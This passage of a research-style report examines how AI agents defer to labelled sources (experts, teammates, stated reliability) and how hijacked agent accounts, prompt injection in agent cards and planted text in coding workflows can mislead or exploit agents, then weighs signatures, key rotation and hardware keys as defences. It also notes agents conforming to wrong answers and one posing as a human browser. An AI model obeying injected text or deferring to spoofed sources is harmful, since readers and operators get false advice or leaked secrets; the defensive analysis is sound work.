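|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From a teammate | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| From an unverified tool | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| No source given | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| From a teammate, but the evidence takes precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

The draft clearly misled the models, and its supposed author made almost no difference. For GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek, most pairs of labels had statistically equivalent effects, to within 5 percentage points. Kimi made too few errors for a firm conclusion. Even a direct instruction to put the evidence first had little effect.

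Other tests in the study also suggest that the content of a draft influences models. When wrong drafts misled a model, it copied the draft's particular mistake in 77 of 82 cases rather than simply becoming confused. In another test, the researchers edited correct drafts, changing only the final answer and at most one sentence. This flipped 9 of 81 correct answers for GPT-4o mini and 10 of 80 for DeepSeek, but only 2 of 83 for Kimi.

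Some of the models' written reasoning mentions the source. When DeepSeek was asked which of two film directors was from the United States, it noted that its teammate "oddly picks" the one born in Hong Kong, then chose him too "for consistency". The word "teammate" may have influenced that choice. But a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused its answer, and DeepSeek was misled just as often when the draft had no source.

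### One job title against a majority

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared how a peer's label and the number of peers who agree affect a model's answer. It tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions from seven datasets. Each model answered a question, saw the answers of six named peers, and then answered again in the same conversation. In some trials, one peer had a title such as "team leader" or "research director".

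| Peers' answers | Correct answers abandoned, no title | Correct answers abandoned, one title |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct, three wrong in different ways | 15.6% | 20.6% |
| All six give the same wrong answer | 62.9% | 65.0% |

A title added 5 points when the peers disagreed and about 2 when they were unanimous. Unanimity itself added 47 points. The reverse effect was much weaker. When all six peers were right, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Part of this gap may arise because the questions a model gets wrong are harder.

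Qu and colleagues also report a much larger apparent effect of titles, but the size of the majority could explain most of it. As the number of peers with titles rose from one to five, models became 28 to 30 points more likely to switch to the answer those peers supported. The peers without titles always supported the opposite answer, so adding titles also changed the vote from one against five to five against one.

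The rates in this study are far higher than those in Soffer and colleagues' study, although three of the four models appear in both. The procedure is a likely reason, because asking a model the same question twice in one conversation may suggest that its first answer was wrong. Even when all six peers said they were unsure, the models changed 25.3% of their answers. A conformity rate therefore means little outside its own experiment, and the useful comparisons are between labels within one study.

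### Experts, friends and other AIs

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found a strong effect for one label in particular. They gave four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. A sentence in the prompt attributed a single answer to one or more friends, domain experts or other language models. That answer was right half the time under every label, so no source was more reliable than another.

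When nine experts were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer to 36.5% of the reading questions, compared with 16.0% when nine language models were wrong. The gap was similar for multi-step reasoning (39.0% against 15.5%) and moral judgment (63.9% against 38.7%). Friends had about as much influence as language models.

These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. With no outside opinion, they got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. Opinions attributed to nine language models therefore raised the error rate by only about 4 to 6 percentage points, while those attributed to nine experts raised it by about 25.

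The researchers also tested what happened when two sources disagreed. When a domain expert and a language model disagreed about a reading question, the tested models changed their original answer in only 7.1% of trials, but 91% of those changes were toward the expert's answer. When a friend replaced the expert, about 60% of the changes were toward the language model's answer.

A source's label can greatly change the probabilities a model gives to possible answers without changing its final answer. Bajaj and Tiganj measured this in Llama, whose probabilities for "yes" and "no" they could read. On the reading questions, when nine sources labeled as language models gave the wrong answer, the log-odds shifted toward that answer by an average of 3.70, multiplying the odds by about 40. When the nine sources were labeled as experts, the average shift was 7.97, a factor of about 2,900. Many answers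 still stayed the same because the model had started out very confident.

### Stated reliability

An account's reputation resembles a claim about how often its owner is right. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested how such claims affect four newer models, using multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They added one sentence that attributed a wrong option to a source. The table shows how often each model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without the sentence.

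| Source of the wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 18.1% |
| Most people who saw the question | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| A subject expert | 37.0% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| A source that is right 20% of the time | 2.6% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
| A source that is right 50% of the time | 2.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 28.2% |
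| A source that is right 90% of the time | 20.3% | 58.6% | 9.6% | 25.9% |

Someone who stole HarborBot's account would post under the AI agent label in the first row, not a human expert's label, and the AI agent label has only a weak effect on most of these models. But if HarborBot is known to be right 90% of the time, the last row applies instead, at least for Claude and Gemma. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the stated reliability, and Qwen followed a usually wrong source as readily as a usually right one.

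Small differences in this table may be noise, because the study doesn't report how often models would have switched to the same wrong option without being told that anyone had chosen it. The models also had to answer without extended reasoning.

The models had good reason to follow the reliable source. They got only about 49% of the questions right without help, so a source that is right 90% of the time deserves a lot of weight. When the expert's answer was correct, the models' accuracy rose to 84.9%. Labels are worth stealing partly because readers often have good reason to use them. A reader agent that ignored all labels would be harder to deceive but would lose this gain in accuracy.

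### Why labels matter in some experiments and not others

The simplest explanation is that the experiments used labels of different strength. Gong and colleagues compared a teammate, an unverified tool and no source at all, none of which suggests special reliability. Bajaj and Tiganj likewise found almost no difference between friends and language models. Soffer and colleagues found an increase of 3.5 points for a model's own group, which falls within the 5-point margin in the test by Gong and colleagues. The results therefore seem to conflict mostly over strong labels such as "expert" and "safety-audited", which Gong and colleagues didn't test.

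The word "unverified" may have made a difference too. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), all nine models were more likely to adopt a wrong arithmetic answer if it came from a tool than if it came from the user.

The amount of content also differed. A participant who says only "C" gives the model nothing to assess except the label and how many others agree. The wrong drafts on HotpotQA included reasoning, and drafts there averaged about 1,240 characters. A detailed argument may reduce the label's influence, but none of these studies varied both the argument and a strong label, so this remains a guess. Forum posts can be of either kind. A post that explains why a shipping route has closed resembles a draft with reasoning, while "this update is safe" is close to a bare answer.

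A majority makes a wrong answer more persuasive, but a source's label can influence an agent without a majority. Ravikiran and Vohra got their largest effect from a single expert. This matters for hijacked accounts because a hijacked account is normally a single source.

Stronger models may be harder to sway, though the evidence is mixed. Soffer and colleagues found that, for models with at least 27 billion parameters, conformity to unlabelled peers exceeded 20% in only 2 of 36 combinations of model and task. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) attributed the same opinion to the model itself, the user or another AI, and found that the source mattered much less in five newer models than in older ones. But not all recent models are resistant, since Gemma 4 followed a wrong expert 66% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.4.

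Reasoning most reliably helps models resist wrong peers when those peers give only their answers, without explanations. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, reasoning reduced the share of correct answers that models abandoned when their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer from 63.9% to 36.5%. It also reduced the share of wrong answers that models corrected when all their peers were right, from 52.7% to 32.5%.

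Reasoning helped less reliably when models were given full drafts. Gong and colleagues found that when the draft contained a natural mistake, reasoning made little difference to three of four models, and GPT-5.4's error rate rose from 15% to 32%. But when the researchers had planted the conflict, DeepSeek's error rate fell from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. This is somewhat reassuring because a credential thief's lie would also be planted, although a skilled thief would try to make it look like an honest mistake.

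A label can also affect how a model rates a text without affecting whether it corrects errors. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, told models either that they had written an answer themselves or that another model had. Models rated the same text about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own. In a separate test, 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. This is only weak evidence that content matters more than the label, because a test in which no model makes a mistake cannot show whether labels cause mistakes.

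The studies suggest that when there is plenty of content, it usually persuades readers more than the source's label does. The label matters more when it attributes real expertise or reliability to the source and the reader has little else to go on.

### Labels without proof

In all these experiments, the label was text in the prompt that the models could not check, but many of them acted on it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes a tool label's influence as depending on the claimed source, not the authenticated one, so anyone who controls the text can produce that influence.

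*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models were especially likely to accept a false claim when it appeared as the official output of a lookup tool. But when a user merely said that the tool had returned that answer, most models shifted toward the claim nearly as much.

If a stranger's post that says "HarborBot has confirmed this" is almost as persuasive as a post from HarborBot, theft could be unnecessary, because the stranger gets much of the benefit without the key. None of these studies compared a name in a platform's author field with the same name in the body of a post, so it is unclear how much more persuasive the key makes a post. Soffer and colleagues recommend authenticating agents outside the model, which would stop strangers from claiming a label but would not stop a thief who has the key.

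### What happens when a trusted account turns

None of these experiments has a reader agent read posts from a named account with a long record that somebody then hijacks. Their labels are mostly general categories introduced in one sentence, and the model has no experience of its own with the source. Bajaj and Tiganj leave reputational history, and sources whose reliability a model could learn over time, to future work.

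Models can learn a peer's track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models reviewed past interactions with four peers and had to pick the most reliable one. Most models picked correctly more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. On a harder set, two small models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) reports that an agent's memories of other agents changed which ones it consulted but did not detectably improve its answers. A thief could benefit from being consulted more often, even if the stolen name did not make each reply more persuasive.

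The closest test is in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026). Each agent first answers ten warm-up questions, and its answers set its initial trust score. The system keeps adjusting the scores to detect agents whose behaviour changes later. But the system's owner evaluates every agent's answers and tells the other agents to treat the scores as their main guide. A forum has no such owner, so agents reading it would have to notice the change themselves.

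A suitable experiment could run on a private copy of a forum. Each reader agent would follow several accounts for a few weeks and find out afterwards whether their advice had been right. HarborBot might be right 95% of the time and another account 60%. All readers would see the same history. The researchers would then publish one false post and randomly vary its author for different readers:

| Author of the false post | What the comparison would reveal |
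|---|---|
| HarborBot, with its long record | How often readers follow a hijacked account |
| The account that was right 60% of the time | Whether the quality of the record matters or only its familiarity |
| A new account | How persuasive the text is without a reputation |
| A new account that says HarborBot agrees | Whether a thief needs the key at all |

The advantage of the stolen name would be the rate at which readers follow HarborBot minus the rate at which they follow the new account. Repeating the experiment with true posts would show whether readers that resist the lie also reject good advice. The researchers should also vary whether the post gives reasons, whether readers can check it, and whether readers reason before acting. They should record actions, such as installing a harmless test package, as well as replies.

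The experiment could continue after the first false post. The impostor could mix true and false posts while the researchers count how many false ones it takes before readers stop following the account. The researchers could then compare how much readers actually rely on the name with how much they should, according to the earlier formula for the value of a name.

Such a test would need to be fairly large. Suppose readers follow the new account's false post 25% of the time, close to the rate at which unlabelled drafts misled GPT-4o mini. The researchers would need about 330 independent trials for each author to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%, and about 1,250 for a rise to 30%. Testing the same posts under every name could reduce both numbers.

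Even if a source's label had no effect on what agents believe, a stolen account would still be useful to a thief because of its audience. Suppose HarborBot's posts reach 1,000 agents and a new account's posts reach 10. If 10% of readers act on a false post regardless of who wrote it, the thief gets 100 victims with the stolen account and 1 with a new one. If HarborBot's name doubles the rate, the thief gets 200. With these numbers, most of the stolen account's value comes from its audience.

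## Signed messages, key rotation and hardware-bound keys

Moltbook's API keys were easy to steal because every agent sent its key with each request and the platform kept a copy. A digital signature lets an agent prove that it holds a secret without sending it.

### How a signature differs from a bearer key

HarborBot's software first generates two linked keys. The signing key stays on the operator's machine. The operator publishes the other one, the public key, for instance on their own website. A signed post then takes four steps:

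1. HarborBot's software computes a hash of the post, a number that changes if anyone alters the text.
2. It combines the hash with the signing key to produce a signature.
3. It sends the post and the signature, but not the signing key.
4. Whoever checks the post computes the hash again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches it.

RSA, a widely used signature method, also works with toy numbers. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, the signing key 7, and the hash of the post 5. With "mod 33" meaning the remainder after division by 33:

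signature = 5⁷ mod 33 = 14

check = 14³ mod 33 = 5

The check returns 5, the hash of the original post, so the signature is valid. If someone edits the post and its hash becomes 6, the check still returns 5 and the post fails. To sign the new text, the forger needs the private exponent, 7. Anyone can find it here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are too large to factor with any known method.

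A platform that stores only public keys has much less to leak. If Moltbook had worked this way, a stranger who read its table of agents could not have used it to post as those agents. But the signing key is still on the operator's computer, where malware can copy it.

An attacker can also reuse a genuine signed post without having the signing key. HarborBot's post "The port is closed" might be true on Monday but false when an attacker reposts it on Friday. The signature should therefore cover the date, the community and a serial number as well as the text.

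### Why the reader should check too

If Moltbook had required signatures but discarded each one after checking it on arrival, an intruder with write access to the database could still have rewritten HarborBot's old posts, as Wiz did with a live post, and readers would have seen nothing wrong. If Moltbook had kept each signature and passed it on with the post, readers could have checked it themselves and found that it didn't match the rewritten text.

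This works only if the reader gets HarborBot's public key from somewhere other than the same database. Otherwise the intruder can replace the key, the text and the signature with a matching set. A key on the operator's website would work, and so would a copy the reader saved before the break-in.

The reading agent also needs a rule for missing signatures, because an intruder who can't forge a signature can delete it. If HarborBot always signs, an unsigned post under its name should fail the check. Ordinary code has to enforce this rule before the post reaches the language model, because anyone could type the words "signature valid" into a post.

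Votes and karma would be as easy to falsify as before. An intruder could also hide an entire post, although a gap in the serial numbers would reveal the omission.

### What a signed agent card covers

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard way for agents from different makers to find each other and exchange tasks. It has detailed rules for signing an agent's description of itself, though it isn't a forum. The Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, now runs the protocol. The current version, 1.0, dates from March 2026.

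Each agent that accepts requests publishes an agent card, which lists the agent's name, description, skills and provider, the web addresses where it takes requests, and how callers must log in. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a software framework, someone who substitutes a false card could send callers to another server, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

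The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out how to sign a card:

1. The provider removes the field that holds signatures, along with most fields that have only default values.
2. It puts the rest into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces.
3. It adds a header that names the signature method and the key. The header may also give a web address for the public key.
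4. It signs the header and the card together.

The client (the program that wants to use the agent) rebuilds the standard form from the card it received and checks the signature against it. The signer and the client must produce exactly the same characters, so a genuine card fails the check if they handle even one default value differently. The documentation for Zeph, an agent program written in Rust, warns that its version of this step has not yet been tested on a card signed with the official software.

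The signature protects only the card, not the messages that follow. The specification's example requests carry a bearer token and no signature, so a thief who copies the token can send requests as that client. The signature's header also doesn't need a date, so someone could serve an old, genuine card that lists a server the provider has since given up. That card would pass verification for as long as the client accepted the key.

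Signing is optional, and the specification only recommends that clients check at least one signature before trusting a card. In AG2, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately. Zeph ignores signatures unless its operator configures it otherwise.

### A valid card from the wrong party

Signing an agent card protects the card's integrity but does not solve the problem of identity, as Ghumare points out in *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide for developers. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) overstates what signing does when it says that signed cards provide cryptographic identity verification.

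An attacker can copy HarborBot's card, change only the address for requests and sign the result with a new key. If the header directs clients to the attacker's public key, the signature will be valid. That shows the card was signed with the matching private key, but the client still has to know whose key it is. Zeph prevents this attack by using only keys that its operator has configured and never fetching them from an address in the card. Its developers chose this mainly to stop cards from directing the program to addresses it shouldn't visit.

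Somebody has to compile those trusted keys. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry of agents, so each organisation must build or buy its own list. Ghumare also warns that a card's description or example prompts can contain a prompt injection. Signing the card would preserve the injection along with the rest of the card's contents.

### Signed web requests

Websites face a related problem because a visiting browser or bot normally identifies itself in a line of text called the User-Agent, which anyone can copy. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a popular AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page, where attackers were trying stolen passwords. That was about 1.5 times the number of genuine agent visits that the security company Cequence counted across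 five industries that week.

Web Bot Auth would let a website check such a name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group has adopted this draft, but it is not yet an internet standard. The agent signs each request and includes the web address where its provider publishes its public keys. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature. *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, by the security company Castle, shows how to check requests from OpenAI's agent. These requests list chatgpt.com as the signer.

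The check identifies chatgpt.com, but not the person who told the agent what to do. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request, but it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission for what it is doing.

At minimum, the signature covers the website and the signer's address, but not the page or the text being sent. Anyone who observes such a request can reuse its signature with different text on the same website until the signature expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, and Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* advises short expiry times because of this risk. Most bots only fetch pages, so the omission rarely matters for them. HarborBot sends posts, so it would also have to add a hash of the post and sign it.

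The draft also requires a website to record which address supplied each key. Without that record, an attacker could publish a key at their own address, get the website to store it, and then send a request that names HarborBot's address but carries the attacker's signature. The website would recognise the key and attribute the request to HarborBot. HarborBot's operator could not prevent this, because the website would never have checked HarborBot's own list of keys.

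Even a full signature on the request would help only the receiving forum, unless the forum kept the signed request and showed it to reader agents, which the draft does not require. Honest agents may not sign at all. Pogorelec describes a consumer agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser while it logged in to a telecom company's site and checked bills.

### Identifiers that no platform issues

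Both methods depend on web addresses, and therefore on whoever controls the domain. A decentralised identifier removes that dependence. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that the agent's side creates the identifier from a public key and controls it with the matching private key. The identifier leads to a document, usually stored on a blockchain, that lists the agent's current public keys and contact addresses. HarborBot could then use one identity on several forums, and no forum could reassign it.

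Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar suits agents badly, because people copy and retire agents quickly across platforms that don't trust each other. But a registrar can refuse an application or settle a dispute over a name. Without one, an attacker can register any number of valid identifiers at almost no cost, as they assume in their threat model. A decentralised identifier can show that the same key-holder has returned, but not that HarborBot and H4rborBot have different owners.

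| Method | What the agent's side signs | Where a checker finds the public key | What a forum would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | A description of the agent | The operator's list of trusted keys, or an address in the signature's header | Signatures on posts |
| Web Bot Auth | Each web request, at least in part | A list at the provider's web address | A hash of the post, and a way to pass the proof to readers |
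| Decentralised identifier | Anything the agent's software chooses | A document the identifier leads to | A way to learn whose identifier it is |

### How long a stolen key stays useful

Suppose HarborBot's operator replaces its key every *L* hours and a thief copies the current key at a random moment. The time left before the next replacement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *L*, so the stolen key works for *L*/2 hours on average. The table combines this with the earlier example of an account with 1,000 followers, who see one of the thief's posts each time they check in. The reach figures are again upper limits.

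| Key replaced every | Average useful life after theft | Followers reached, checking every 4 hours | Followers reached, checking every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 125 | 750 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 917 | 990 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 997 | 1,000 |

Rotating keys daily hardly reduces the number of agents that see at least one bad post. Hourly rotation helps a lot if followers check every four hours, but much less if they check more often, as they do on Moltbook.

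Rotation is most valuable when nobody notices the theft. If the operator discovers it after *D* hours and cancels the key at once, and *D* is no more than *L*, the average useful life is

*D* − *D*² / 2*L*

If an operator discovers a theft after six hours, the thief can use the key for an average of 5.25 hours with daily rotation and just under 6 with monthly rotation. Switching from monthly to daily rotation therefore makes little difference for an operator who reliably spots thefts within hours, but it cuts the average from 15 days to 12 hours for one who never spots them.

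Operators should also rotate keys at regular intervals. If an operator alternates between keys that last 1 hour and keys that last 47, the average lifetime is still 24 hours, but a theft at a random time nearly always takes a 47-hour key. A stolen key works for about 23 hours on average, almost twice as long as with daily rotation.

All this assumes that the thief copied the key once and no longer has access to HarborBot's machine. Malware that stays on the machine can copy each new key as it appears, so rotation doesn't lock the thief out.

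### When the thief changes the key first

A new key is useful only if readers accept it, and the simplest way to get them to do so is to sign its announcement with the old key. HarborBot, for example, publishes "my new key is B" and signs it with key A. But a thief who has copied A can publish "my new key is C" first. Readers then retire A and accept C, and they reject the operator's later announcement of B because it is signed with a retired key, so the operator loses the account. If the two statements reach readers in different orders, some will follow the operator and others the thief.

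The authority to change keys should therefore depend on something that the signing key doesn't give access to. In Web Bot Auth, this is the provider's web address. The provider adds a new key to the list there, waits, and removes the old one. A thief with only the signing key can't edit the list, but one who breaks into the provider's website can. Meunier and Major say that rotation is impossible when a website identifies an agent only by its key, because a new key is a new identity.

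A2A allows several signatures on one card so that a provider can sign with both the old and new keys during a changeover. This alone doesn't stop a thief who has the old key, because the thief can also produce a card with two signatures, and a client that accepts any card with one familiar signature will accept it.

A recovery key is a more general answer. The operator creates it at the start, keeps it offline and publishes a rule that only this key can replace the everyday signing key. A thief who takes HarborBot's signing key can then publish posts but can't take over the account permanently. But the operator must protect the recovery key from both loss and theft, and precautions against one can increase the risk of the other. For example, keeping extra copies in case one is lost makes theft more likely.

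Splitting the recovery authority reduces the risks of both theft and loss. Suppose three people each hold a recovery key, any two of them can approve a change, and each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being lost. The chance that a thief gets the two keys needed is about 0.03%, and so is the chance that at least two keys are lost. With a single recovery key, each risk would be 1%.

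An operator can also commit to the next key in advance, a method called pre-rotation. When HarborBot starts using key A, its operator generates key B and publishes a hash of B's public half. The hash doesn't reveal the key. To rotate, the operator publishes B's public half, signs the change with B and includes a hash of the following key, C. Readers hash B's public half and compare the result with the hash they saved. A thief who has A can't present a matching key, so they can't switch HarborBot to a key of their own before the operator rotates to B.

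This protects the succession of keys but not the posts, since the thief can still sign posts with A until the operator rotates keys. It also fails if B's private key is in the same folder as A's. A reader that first meets HarborBot after the theft could receive a false starting point, unless it can get the original commitment from a source the thief doesn't control.

### How readers learn that a key is no longer valid

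Moltbook could revoke every bearer key on its own server. When readers check signatures themselves, each reader has to learn that a stolen key has been revoked, and until then will keep accepting posts the thief signs with it.

A reader can fetch the current list of keys before every check, but this is slow and reveals what it is reading, so most will save the list for a while. If readers refresh it every 24 hours at different times, a revocation takes 12 hours on average to reach them and 24 at worst. This delay adds to the time the operator took to notice the theft. Rotating a key every hour therefore helps little if readers keep the same list for a day.

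A2A's rules forbid clients to verify a card with a revoked key, but they don't specify how a client learns that a key has been revoked. They also encourage clients to save cards because the contents rarely change. In the Web Bot Auth draft, a newer version of a website's key list takes precedence over an older one, even if it omits a key that the older one contained. This prevents anyone from restoring a revoked key by supplying an old list.

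A thief may also try to keep readers from getting the new list. This works if a reader accepts the old key whenever it can't reach the list. But if the reader refuses every post until it can, a brief fault at the operator's website causes it to reject HarborBot's real posts too. A sensible compromise is to accept harmless posts for a limited time and refuse any that recommend an action.

Revocation notices must also be authenticated, or a stranger could silence HarborBot by falsely reporting that its key was stolen. Readers can safely accept a revocation signed by the key being revoked, because a thief who sent one would lose their own access. Naming a replacement key is much more dangerous and should require the recovery key or the earlier commitment.

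### What becomes of old posts

Suppose HarborBot's operator finds out on Friday that someone copied the bot's key on Tuesday. Posts from Wednesday are doubtful, and so are posts dated Monday, because the thief chooses the date on anything they sign. They can write a post today and date it a month ago, and the signature will still be valid.

After a signing key is stolen, readers can reject every post signed with it, which is safe but also discards the posts the agent wrote before the theft. To keep those posts, readers need evidence of when they were written that the thief couldn't have created later. An independent service could provide this by recording the hash of each post and the time it appeared. If the service recorded a post on Monday and the key was copied on Tuesday, the thief couldn't have used the copied key to write that post.

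A hash chain makes this easier. Each post includes the hash of the one before it, so anyone who saved the latest hash on Monday can detect later changes to any post up to that point. The operator can also compare the old posts with a private copy and sign the genuine ones again with the new key, but readers then have to trust the operator's account of which ones were genuine.

An operator who regrets a post can claim that a thief wrote it, and may even leak the agent's signing key to make the claim believable. An independent record of when posts appeared and when the operator reported the theft limits this excuse, because the operator can't use it to disown posts made before the supposed theft.

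### A key that software cannot copy

None of the recovery methods above prevents a thief from copying the signing key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design published in November, aims to prevent this. It adapts passkeys, which people use to log in to websites without a password. A phone or laptop holds a separate private key for each site in a protected chip, and the browser determines which site each key is for. An agent can't use an ordinary passkey because every login needs a gesture from a person.

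Ganesan cites evidence that agents rely heavily on secrets that anyone can copy. In an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools, 53% used fixed API keys or similar tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a system for granting limited access. A survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in the configuration files for such servers, of which 2,117 still worked.

Ganesan then examines five incidents and judges how each would have gone under the new design.

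| Incident | What happened | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub prompt injection (2025) | A planted message led an agent to publish the contents of private code repositories | Contained, because the agent could use only named repositories |
| Comment and Control (2026) | The title of a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents, which leaked secrets | Blocked, because the agents would have no secrets to leak |
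| Coding-agent exploits (2025–2026) | Branch names and settings files stole tokens or got around safeguards | Contained, because a separate program would enforce the rules |
| Nx "s1ngularity" (2025) | Malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines | Blocked, because the disk would hold no credentials |
| Shai-Hulud worm (2025–2026) | A worm stole publishing tokens and spread through its victims' own packages | Blocked, because a person would approve each publication and the keys would work on one machine only |

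Ganesan derives four classes of failure from these. Agents and other programs on the same machine can read the secrets. Safeguards run inside the agent, where hostile text can disable them. Credentials permit far more than the task needs and last far too long. Services can't distinguish an agent's actions from its operator's or identify who authorised them.

In the proposed design, a separate program called the authenticator controls keys inside a security chip. HarborBot's operator uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the allowed services and actions and sets an expiry date. Before HarborBot posts, the authenticator checks the mandate and has the chip sign the request. The signed data include the action, a single-use challenge from the service and a counter that must rise each time. If the counter hasn't risen, the key may have been copied, so the service revokes it. The software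 that runs the agent supplies the service's address from the live connection, so an injected instruction can't make the model log in to an impostor.

For risky actions, the authenticator sends a summary to the operator's phone and waits for approval. It also keeps a signed, hash-chained log, and each service receives the latest hash. This gives outsiders the kind of dated evidence needed to verify old posts. Revocation uses Shared Signals, a standard for security alerts between services. When the operator's organisation sends an alert, the authenticator destroys the affected keys.

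Nobody has built the full system. The outcomes in the table are Ganesan's own judgments, and the design was a response to the same five incidents used to test it, so the good results are unsurprising. A fairer test would use a working version and attacks chosen by someone else.

The largest technical weakness is on desktop computers. A chip can keep a key secret, but most operating systems can't prove to the chip which program is requesting a signature. The authenticator is meant to serve only programs it started, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check and get signatures from the chip without copying HarborBot's key. A copied API key would work from anywhere, while this attack works only as long as the attacker has access to that machine, which ends when the operator cleans or disconnects it.

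Ganesan also acknowledges that people may approve prompts without reading them. This matters for the worm because the design blocks it partly by asking a person to approve each publication. Routine forum posts would probably need no approval, since approving one every half hour might save a person little work over writing them.

### A valid signature on bad advice

The main objection to all these methods is that a valid signature shows which key signed a post, not whether the agent is uncorrupted or its advice is sound. If an injected instruction reaches HarborBot, the agent will request a signature on the attacker's text, and a chip will sign it just as readily as software using a key stored in a file. Signing Ash's false accusation in the *Agents of Chaos* tests would only have made it look more official. Otsuka and colleagues add that even an uncorrupted agent is unpredictable, because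 the same model can respond differently to the same input.

They also looked for a standard that fills this gap and found none. Of the ten standards and guidance documents they graded in April 2026, they judged only one ready for use. It is a system for identifying running programs, and it doesn't cover permissions. They graded A2A "partial" because its signatures protect only integrity. The five gaps they describe include checking what an agent intends, holding someone responsible when agents delegate to other agents, and keeping an agent's identity intact. They believe closing these gaps needs basic research as well as engineering.

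One reply is that signatures solve a narrower problem that is still worth solving. The benefit can be estimated with the earlier formula for the value of a name, *r* − *h*(*r* − *m*). With *r* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.05 again, suppose an attacker controls 5% of HarborBot's posts, so that a post is right with probability 0.905. If stolen keys account for four of those five percentage points and better keys prevent all the thefts, the probability rises to 0.941. If thefts account for only one point and injected instructions for the other four, it rises to 0.914. Nobody has published the real proportions for any forum, so it is hard to know how much signing would improve the advice agents read.

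Ramil and colleagues propose to check the agent as well as its key, because someone could register a valid identifier, earn a good reputation and then secretly swap the model. Their framework ties the identity to a hash of the model and compares the agent's behaviour over time with what that model should do. This might catch a crude swap. But an injected instruction leaves the model unchanged, so its hash still matches, and a single false recommendation among hundreds of normal posts would barely affect an average. Cequence's advice to watch behaviour worked on the fake agent at the marketplace because that agent's only activity was 414,210 failed logins.

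Limits on authority seem more promising, since they don't require anyone to detect the corruption. Ganesan's mandates restrict what an agent may do at a service, and a forum could similarly limit what an account may post about. HarborBot's operator might sign a statement that the account reports shipping delays and never recommends software. A reader's program could then discard an installation instruction from HarborBot even if its signature was valid. HarborBot's shipping reports could still be wrong, and somebody would have to classify each post, probably with another language model.

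Signatures could also make readers too trusting. A "verified" badge next to a signed post might sway them much as the unproven safety labels did in the tests by Soffer and colleagues. Anyone who stole the key would get the badge too. A reader's software could instead give the model a narrower description, such as "signed with the key HarborBot has used since March".

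## Reputation scores for agents: the ERC-8004 registries

A signature can show that HarborBot has used the same key since March, but not whether its shipping reports since then have been right. A reputation score adds a summary of others' opinions of the account's past work, which helps a reader judge how often the genuine agent is right. It doesn't help the reader tell whether someone else now controls the account.

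Moltbook's karma was a reputation score stored by a single company. ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping agents' identities and ratings on public blockchains, where no company can quietly edit them. Its contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agents in blockchain-based markets by October. The standard is meant for agents that hire and pay one another, not for forums, but a forum account could link to its agent's ERC-8004 record.

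### Two old weaknesses

Reputation systems rely on reports from accounts, which are usually easy to create. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the standard reference on Sybil attacks, John Douceur argued that one party can almost always pose as many unless a central authority vouches for each identity. An attacker can use the extra accounts to raise a bad agent's rating or lower a good one's.

The other weakness is that an agent with a bad reputation can drop its name and register a new one. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Suppose an established agent earns $100 a month, a newcomer earns $60, and a newcomer needs three months to become established. An agent that cheats and starts again under a new name loses 3 × $40 = $120, so cheating is profitable whenever it brings in more than that. If clients refused to hire newcomers for three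 months, the loss would rise to $300, but honest newcomers would bear it too, and this burden on them is the social cost in the title.

### The three registries

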